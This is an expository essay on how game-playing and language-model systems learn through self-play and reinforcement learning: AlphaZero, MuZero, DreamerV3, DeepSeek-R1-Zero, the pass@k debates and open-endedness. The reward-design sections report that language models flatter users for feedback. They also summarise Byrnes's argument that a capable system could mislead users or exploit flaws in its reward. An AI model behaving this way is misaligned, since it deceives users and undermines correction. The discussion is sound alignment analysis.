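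Starting from human games wasn't enough to keep a program close to human conventions, because training without the penalty gradually moved it away from them. In matches among programs, one that started as an imitator and then improved by unrestricted self-play scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The penalty still allowed original play, such as the risky opening Diplodocus developed as Germany, which Zijlstra admired but wouldn't adopt.

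People who argue for removing human data often treat human habits as errors that experience will correct. A joseki, a standard corner sequence in Go, can be such an error. But in Diplomacy, whether a supporting move is good depends partly on what the other players expect. A program that discards those players' conventions loses information it needs to succeed, and it can't recover that information by playing against itself.

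Language is the clearest case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that a program trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not speak English. Even if Ineffable Intelligence's system developed its own language, it would have to learn a human one to talk to people.

### What human text does and doesn't supply

Language models learn from human text, so they might have the conventions that self-taught programs lack. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this with nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall.

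If Alice and Bob have no agreed code, Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. A signal earns 10 if Bob reads it correctly and −10 if he doesn't, so it averages 0 with a partner who is equally likely to use either code. Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the usual signal for "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for "dog".

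Stronger models weren't reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose to remove the wall, while GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made some of them signal more, but they still didn't use a consistent code.

Human text helped in a game where alphabetical order suggested an obvious match between letters and numbers. Separately written programs chose the same match almost every time, whereas earlier methods that ignore labels choose a safe option with a lower reward. But meaning could also hinder play. When one lever had a slightly higher reward than the others and another had a big red arrow on it, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

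Human data therefore helps with coordination when people already share a convention that fits the situation. People have no common code for cats, dogs and light bulbs, so the models made one up, much as self-play settles on an arbitrary lever. Hayler and colleagues fixed the problem in this game by telling both models to avoid any signal that an equally good alternative could replace. The models then removed the wall and earned the guaranteed 5 points. In games where the partners could have built a code as they played, the same instruction made them play too cautiously to try.

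## What designers still supply when human data is removed

A program that learns chess without human games still starts with a good deal that people gave it. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues give a short list of the program's "domain knowledge". The table adds to that list the search and the reward, which they treat as part of the method.

| What DeepMind supplied | What it did in chess |
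|---|---|
| The rules, as a perfect simulator | Computed the exact position after any move, whether the game was over and who had won |
| An encoding of positions and moves | Turned a position into 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, and a move into one of 4,672 options |
| A network design | Looked for the same local patterns everywhere on the board |
| Tree search | Ran 800 simulations before each move in training |
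| A reward | Scored a finished game as +1, 0 or −1 |
| The typical game length and number of legal moves | Determined when to call a long game a draw and how much random noise to add for exploration |

Some of the grids held facts that a picture of the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle. The program also set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so it never had to learn which moves the rules forbid.

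### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treats the abilities of a mind or machine as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

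AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it much more than the rules of Go. They wrote its tree search by hand. They chose a type of network suited to Go, where a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it occurs on the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning. This isn't true in chess, where pawns only move forwards, so the designers of AlphaZero, which played both games, left it out.

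Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen pixels, the score and a list of joystick actions. It wasn't given the rules and didn't use tree search. Marcus assumes that the Atari program couldn't have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra built-in structure.

One reply is that none of this is knowledge of how to play well. The rules specify how a bishop moves but not how many pawns it is worth. Stockfish's developers supplied such knowledge, including piece values, measures of king safety, a book of openings and tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. AlphaZero had none of these, and some of what its designers did supply hardly mattered. When DeepMind replaced the encoding of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost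 the same.

AlphaZero had no human examples or advice, but rules and strategy aren't completely separate. AlphaGo Zero's slowness to learn ladders suggests that a network's design can influence which strategies it learns first. Tree search is useful only for problems where looking ahead helps. Marcus also cites a theorem that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so any learner has to start with some assumptions.

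Much of this dispute is about what "blank slate" means. But Marcus also predicted that DeepMind was unlikely to have the same success if it removed more of the built-in knowledge.

### Learning the rules, the world and the learning method

DeepMind removed the simulator less than two years later. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, a program that plans with a model it has learned. The model has three parts:

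1. The first turns the current position, or recent screens from a video game, into a set of numbers.
2. The second takes those numbers and an imagined move, and produces a new set of numbers and a predicted reward.
3. The third uses any such set to predict which moves are worth considering and how the game will end.

The model trains by starting from a position in a recorded self-play game and following the next five moves. Training adjusts all three parts so that their predictions match the search's move probabilities, the game's result and any rewards along the way. The model's internal numbers needn't resemble a board, as long as they lead to good predictions.

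MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. It also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. Marcus's prediction was therefore wrong about the rules, but he has a better case on tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

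MuZero still relied on people for the search method and the reward. The game environment also supplied the legal moves for the current position, though not for the positions MuZero predicted during search. The input encoding also reflected some knowledge of the rules. MuZero's designers gave it the last 100 chess positions, compared with eight for AlphaZero, so that it could predict draws correctly, including those under the 50-move rule.

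DreamerV3 learned in a much less orderly setting, the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three networks. A world model learns to predict what will happen after each action, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor and critic train on sequences that the world model generates. These last only 16 steps, or less than a second of play, so the critic has to estimate any reward that comes later. In the real game, DreamerV3 follows the actor without a tree search.

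DreamerV3's task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. It found diamonds in all ten training runs, each using one graphics processor and no data from human play. An earlier program, VPT, needed recordings of people playing and 720 graphics processors.

However, people had made the task easier. DreamerV3 could craft a tool with a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual because the program would rarely have held down a button for hundreds of consecutive steps. It also received rewards in 12 stages, for the items that lead up to a diamond, such as an iron pickaxe. These rewards are closer to advice on how to play well than anything DeepMind gave AlphaZero. If only diamonds had been rewarded, DreamerV3 would have had to discover that it needed the pickaxe.

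The researchers left out human play to suit one experiment, then returned to it in the next version, Dreamer 4. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how Dreamer 4 learned its world model from recordings of people playing, began by imitating them, and then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes.

People usually supply the learning method too. In the noughts-and-crosses program, for example, a person chose the formula for updating the value estimates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as value estimates. Five years later, some of the same researchers had a system that discovered a strong learning rule.

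Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, describes a system in which one network, the meta-network, serves as the learning rule and determines how game-playing programs change in response to experience. A population of these programs learns Atari games under the rule. The system then estimates how small changes to the rule would have affected their learning, makes the ones that help, and repeats the process.

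The resulting rule outperformed several human-designed ones on the games used to train it and on some tasks that were not. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule came to use predictions of its own, which captured upcoming large rewards and how varied the program's future choices would be.

People designed the system's space of possible rules, and Lehman thinks it excludes truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning. People would need new ideas to widen it. The system also improved its rule through many small steps, and Lehman doubts that such a process can produce boundless innovation.

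### Why the reward is different

MuZero, DreamerV3 and the discovered rule each automated work that designers used to do, but designers still set the reward for all three. The reward differs from the parts already automated because it is the standard for judging everything else in training. A learned model of chess is better if it leads to more wins, and a learning rule is better if it leads to higher scores.

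A program that can choose its own reward has no independent way to test whether a new reward is better than the old one. If it judges by the old reward, it will accept a change only when the change leads to more of what the old reward measures, so the old reward will still determine what the program pursues. It could judge by the new reward instead, but then almost any change could look like an improvement. For example, the program might give itself 1 point for every move and have nothing left to learn.

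Suppose program A beats program B in 90 games out of 100. A is the better player if the aim is to win, but the worse one if the aim is to lose. Playing another million games would show more precisely which moves lead to which results, but it wouldn't determine which result to aim for. Marcus notes that a person can easily switch to playing to lose, while AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch. Someone would also have to give it the new reward.

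A fixed reward can still produce varied behaviour. Silver and Sutton cite the hypothesis that maximising even one simple reward could lead to broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. Minecraft is a small example, since getting a diamond involves mining, crafting and smelting. The hypothesis doesn't explain how a system could come to have a different goal.

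Outside games, deciding what the goal should be is also hard. Lehman calls designing reliable rewards for complex real-world tasks an unsolved problem, and cites language models that flatter users to get good feedback.

### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that changes with experience. A neural network would take the system's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. If the user asked for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user then reported dissatisfaction, training would adjust the combination.

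Suppose the network starts by giving 1 point for every 1,000 steps walked in a day. The user reports feeling exhausted, and the network adds 5 points for every hour of sleep.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | First reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk until late | 20,000 | 5 hours | 20 | 45 |
| Walk less and rest | 9,000 | 8 hours | 9 | 49 |

The system now prefers the second plan. Silver and Sutton hope that the same process could deal with more dangerous mistakes. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the system's goals will perfectly match what people want.

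In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the mix of measurements changes, but always to improve the user's feedback. They accept in a footnote that one could regard this feedback as the system's single overall reward. The system would then be finding better ways to satisfy users, but its designers would still have decided that satisfying users is the goal.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he expects powerful future systems to have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But he strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people.

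One of Byrnes's reasons is that he expects the "usual agent debugging loop" to eventually fail catastrophically. In this loop, developers train a system, see it do something they don't want, change the reward and train it again. This works only as long as people can recognise a fault and can still correct it. A capable system trained to improve users' feedback could do so by misleading them, for example by persuading someone that they feel fit, which would earn the same report as making them fit.

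In the post *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. A person who hears "improve my fitness" knows that taking a drug to slow the heart doesn't count, but a formula that rewards a low heart rate would reward the drug too. This applies less directly to Silver and Sutton's reward, a trained network that could take the user's words into account. But the network would still have to get such cases right while another system was being trained to score as highly as possible, including by exploiting the network's mistakes.

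Byrnes also raises goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. This could happen even with a perfect reward. The training photos with a red corner pixel were ambiguous in the same way.

A reader commenting on Byrnes's first post suggests that developers may have to solve much of the problem anyway, because systems that exploit flaws in their rewards might never reach extreme capabilities. This argument is plausible for flaws that visibly hurt performance, but less reassuring about flattery, which users can mistake for good performance.

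Silver and Sutton are more cautious than Byrnes suggests, since they write only that people can "often" correct a bad reward and that more research is needed. But Byrnes is right that their proposal depends on feedback remaining honest and correction remaining possible as the system becomes more capable, and they don't explain how to ensure either.

### Rewards for curiosity

Another idea is to reward a system for finding something new or surprising. Silver and Sutton mention curiosity among the older techniques for helping programs discover new behaviour and avoid getting stuck in a routine. A simple version adds a bonus that shrinks as a situation becomes familiar:

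total reward = task reward + b / √(number of visits)

If b is 1, the first visit earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Other versions reward surprise, measured by how badly the program predicted what happened next. As its predictions improve, the same event earns less, and the program has to look for events it can't yet predict well.

A curiosity reward leaves designers with less to specify, because they don't have to list in advance the discoveries they want. A curious program might find the iron pickaxe in Minecraft without a reward for that particular item. What earns a reward also changes as the program learns.

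But the formula stays the same. People choose what to measure and how large b should be, and training gives the program no way to reduce the weight on novelty relative to other goals. DreamerV3 had a simpler bonus, a small reward for varied choices, and its designers gave it the same weight in every task.

Novelty is also a poor guide to value. A program rewarded for novelty can earn reward by rearranging dirt blocks in Minecraft, and one rewarded for surprise can earn it forever by watching random static, which nobody can learn to predict. One remedy is to reward improvement in the program's predictions instead of surprise, so that static earns nothing. Curiosity rewards address two of Boden's tests for a creative idea, novelty and surprise, but designers still have to supply a standard of value.

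## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their human text

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a model's result, for example by comparing an answer with the known one or running code against tests. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. It doesn't depend on a user's opinion or a measure of novelty, and it is the closest thing a language model has to the final score of a Go game. Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards takes a model beyond the human text it first learned from or only makes it better at using what it learned there.

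### What "zero" means in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*) skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

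Unlike AlphaGo Zero, whose network began with random numbers, R1-Zero started from a base model that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes this text as web pages and e-books, with a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. The "Zero" in R1-Zero's name therefore means that DeepSeek used no worked solutions in the training after the base model.

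People also supplied the questions and the correct answers. DeepSeek took about 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, and left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. (AlphaProof avoids this problem by working in Lean.) Regardless of how it reasoned, the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer and could earn an equally weighted reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

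| Test | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths contest for American high-school students | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems | About 55% | About 90% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA, short questions about obscure facts | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions about format | 58.6% | 46.6% |

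The AIME questions came out before DeepSeek finished collecting its training text, so the base model might have seen some of them. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but this filter doesn't catch paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on the same base, solved 75% of the 2025 contest, which took place after its training. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

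Practice on maths, code and science questions teaches few obscure facts, so the SimpleQA result probably means the training made the model better at retrieving facts it had already absorbed.

R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But the longer version of the paper points out that the base model had seen a great deal of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

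Some of that reasoning might have come from other AI models. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates the first model trained to reason at length. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for its developers' own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without copying an earlier reasoning model, but it needs a good base model. In DeepSeek's first attempts, two small general-purpose models barely improved on AIME problems and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

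### The group-relative update

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Leaving out the reward for format, the advantages look like this:

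| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, but if all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often with the problems that would extend the model's abilities. If a model solves a problem 1 time in 100, about 85% of its groups of 16 contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem 1 time in 10,000, 99.8% contain none.

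Self-play in Go avoids this because one of the two copies always wins, but the difficulty of an exam question does not adjust to the learner's strength. Some researchers try to match difficulty to ability by having models write their own problems.

Unlike R1-Zero, AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that chose better moves than its network could alone. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search for text but abandoned it. A model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a player can continue a chess game, and when DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on poor solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. R1-Zero therefore had only its own answers to learn from, with no search to find better ones.

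The update also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, had a similar penalty that kept it close to human play throughout training. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its base model over 10,400 steps.

### Giving the base model more attempts

If training only reinforces answers that a model already produces, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

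The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
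| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43.

Both can happen if, for example, a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes those rates to 90% and 0%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average of A and B | Trained model, average of A and B |
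|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model solves A within a few attempts but never solves B.

B might disappear because of how the group-relative update works. Nearly every group of answers to A contains a success, so A shapes the network constantly, but only about 15% of the groups for B contain one. Changes that help with A can weaken the rare line of reasoning that solves B, and little in the training restores it. Yue and colleagues also tried making the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still did better at large k.

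The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it hadn't solved before. Training therefore added very little, though Yue and colleagues overstate this when they write that it doesn't enable models to solve new problems.

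The loss at large k isn't universal either. On an easier set of problems, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps but later fell below its starting value. The training runs were also short. The one in the table produced about 460,000 answers, compared with more than 5 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, ProRL, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve.

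Imitation did better than reinforcement learning in this test. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every value of k. DeepSeek found a similar advantage with a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 instead. Guo and colleagues argue that imitating people caps a model's performance, but a small model can exceed its base model's limits more quickly by learning from a stronger reasoner than through its own reinforcement learning.

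### What pass@k can and cannot measure

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024, the maximum Yue and colleagues allowed on this contest, 64% of the time.

To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison without the problems that a model could guess, which left 18 of the 30, and found a similar pattern. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results are more reliable because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

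Even careful readers can miss mistakes, though. One of the two base-model answers that Yue and colleagues print as correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. The method is also sound, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

Pass@k is also hard to interpret, because it can't distinguish a problem the model rarely solves from one it can never solve. Suppose a base model solves problem C 1 time in 100,000 and a trained model solves it half the time. The base model's pass@256 on C is about 0.3%, so solving C would look like a new ability, even though the base model would eventually have solved it. With enough attempts, a program that chose tokens at random would also solve C. Whether training "adds" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts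 one considers realistic.

Luke and Cronin would count an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 as a transformation. Yue and colleagues ask a question closer to Boden's, whether an idea could have been found at all. In practice, they approximate this by whether it can be found in a few hundred attempts.

Users often need a model that answers correctly with some reliability. A base model that answers correctly once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. Lean can do this for proofs, but most questions have no such check. A majority vote helps little if the correct answer is rare. In DeepSeek's tests, a vote over 64 answers raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

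### When skills combine

Making a model more reliable at single steps can let it solve longer problems. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 0.15%. At 90% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would then extend the range of problems the model can solve to include ones that chain those steps together.

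Several experiments test whether models can combine skills in this way. In the Countdown task, a model must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation that the model could reuse. After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produced trees with shapes that had not appeared in training.

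The models learned balanced calculations such as (8 − 3) × (6 + 1) before lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on lopsided ones that nest to the right, such as 20 − (2 × (9 − 3)). One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to write the 20 before calculating what to subtract from it.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of maths problems in which the answer to the first is a number needed in the second. This improved performance on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69.4% of these right, compared with 40.3% for one trained on single problems of the same kind. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73.7% and 46.4%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but not that the base models could never have solved them.

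Results are worse when the skills are less alike. *OMEGA* (2025) tests three kinds of generalisation in mathematics (exploratory, compositional and transformative), which closely resemble Boden's three kinds of creativity. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on the individual skills, often to above 69%. But training a model on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve its accuracy on problems that combined the two. In most settings, accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

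The difference may be whether the problem includes instructions for combining the skills. A chained problem includes the instruction to carry a number forward, but in a problem that mixes divisors and polynomials, the model has to work out how they connect. If it never finds the connection, all its answers fail, so there are no correct answers for the update to reinforce.

### Help with the hardest problems

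Cai and colleagues tried to get models past this point by giving them a little help. Their method has three steps, which they repeated three times:

1. Let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times, and record how many attempts it needs.
2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond its reach, and train it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to them.
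3. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems whose difficulty suits the model's current ability.

They applied this to five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two years of AIME problems and a set of 500 others. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across the five models, a base model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts in 538 cases, and training made 226 of them solvable.

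However, the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models also lost the ability to solve 38 problems they could solve before. Even training designed to extend what a model can solve can make it lose some of its rarer solutions.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% on the set of 500 problems. But it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, slightly more than the new method did. So reinforcement learning without a teacher can sometimes widen the range of problems a model can solve.

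Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models, which has 8 billion parameters and had learned from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for an older and slightly smaller model of the same kind. This could be because the test cut off long answers, in which case part of the improvement might come from learning to finish within the limit.

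Cai and colleagues also reintroduced the worked examples that DeepSeek had removed, in the form of the teacher's solutions. Only 20 problems per round needed them, so a small amount of imitation seems to have made a much larger set of problems available to reinforcement learning. AlphaProof's human proofs may have played the same role on a larger scale.

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve when the model already succeeds occasionally, or when it can build a solution from steps it has practised. It achieves little when every attempt fails, and it can narrow that range when the model comes to rely on a few familiar solutions. The tests used fairly small models on school and competition mathematics, so they don't establish the limits of the systems behind the proofs of 2026. Those proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning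 contributed to them.

### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary prose

AlphaGo Zero gave up some of the joseki it had rediscovered. R1-Zero similarly dropped a human convention by sometimes switching between English and Chinese within one answer, and its reasoning was often hard to read. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, so switching languages did not lower it.

DeepSeek corrected this in the later model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding another reward:

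language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

Ignoring the reward for layout, a correct answer with 60% of its reasoning in the target language earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If all the reasoning is in the target language, a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns 1. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep to one language, but not if doing so makes the answer wrong.

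DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well in maths but slightly worse in programming.

This is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model to reason. If it were a much better way to think, preventing it should have reduced performance more, at least in a model of this size. R1-Zero more likely began mixing languages because its training didn't reward keeping to one, whereas a Go program drops a joseki because another move wins more often.

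A shared language, unlike a joseki, is also a convention in David Lewis's sense, so following it matters only when others need to understand what is said. During training, only R1-Zero itself read its reasoning, much as the self-play Hanabi programs exchanged hints only with their own copies.

R1-Zero stayed fairly close to human language, however. It mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its base model's training text, but didn't invent a new language. Mixing them is at most a small step towards the non-human ways of thinking that Silver and Sutton expect.

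To make DeepSeek-R1 readable, DeepSeek added a reward and also prepared new training examples. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained its base model to imitate a few thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning again. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek warns that this style might lead users to trust the model too much, and says the style mostly reflects the company's engineering.

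After imitating the rewritten examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek blames the small number of examples. Further training raised the score to 79.8% in the finished DeepSeek-R1, but on a Chinese olympiad that model scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. Too much else changed between the two models to attribute the gap to readable prose alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond human habits of thought, and says it chose the more readable style mainly for its users.

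## Learners that make their own tasks and environments

DeepSeek-R1-Zero practised on questions that people had written. Once a model can answer all its practice questions, it has nothing more to learn from them, and someone has to write harder ones. In Go self-play, the opponent gets stronger as the learner does, but the task is always to win at Go. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that no amount of practice at one fixed task will produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They think a learner needs new problems as well as new solutions, and should make the problems itself.

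### The case against fixed goals

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who helped write the paper, had already argued in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that aiming directly at an ambitious goal is often a poor way to reach it. Budd and Scarfe explain that the steps that lead to such a goal may look nothing like it. YouTube, for instance, began as a video dating site. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the computer, which depended on electricity and vacuum tubes that people had developed for other purposes. A funder who wanted faster calculation and backed only better abacuses would have turned down the research that led to the computer.

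Stanley and Lehman turned this idea into an algorithm called novelty search. Suppose the exit of a maze is just behind a wall, and the only way round first leads away from it. A program rewarded for getting closer to the exit will get stuck at the wall. Novelty search favours programs that end up where earlier ones haven't, so the search eventually runs out of dead ends and finds the way round.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than the maze, because they are successes picked in hindsight. Many people follow their curiosity and find nothing useful. People and machines also reach distant goals they set in advance, as the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But that proof used tools number theorists had developed largely for other problems, which fits the argument about unexpected steps.

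### Novel and learnable

Novelty alone isn't enough, because most new things are worthless. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer sees the products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The definition has two conditions:

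- **Novelty:** for any later product T, there is an even later one, T′, that is harder to predict, so error(t, T′) > error(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more products makes any later one easier to predict, so error(t′, T) < error(t, T) whenever t′ is larger than t.

With made-up numbers, the errors of an observer watching an open-ended system might look like this:

| Products seen so far | Error on product 40 | Error on product 50 | Error on product 60 |
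|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The errors grow from left to right because later products are stranger, and shrink from top to bottom because the observer is learning. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once an observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing more to discover. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

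Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student could find the designs both surprising and instructive, but a mouse couldn't learn from them, and an alien who knew everything about flight wouldn't be surprised by them.

By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, because its successive policies surprised them and they could learn from its play. Open-endedness is not the same as transformation, because someone who thinks self-play only explores the space fixed by the rules of Go can still accept that the exploration was open-ended. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo narrow, and say that people find its discoveries novel and learnable largely because people invented the game.

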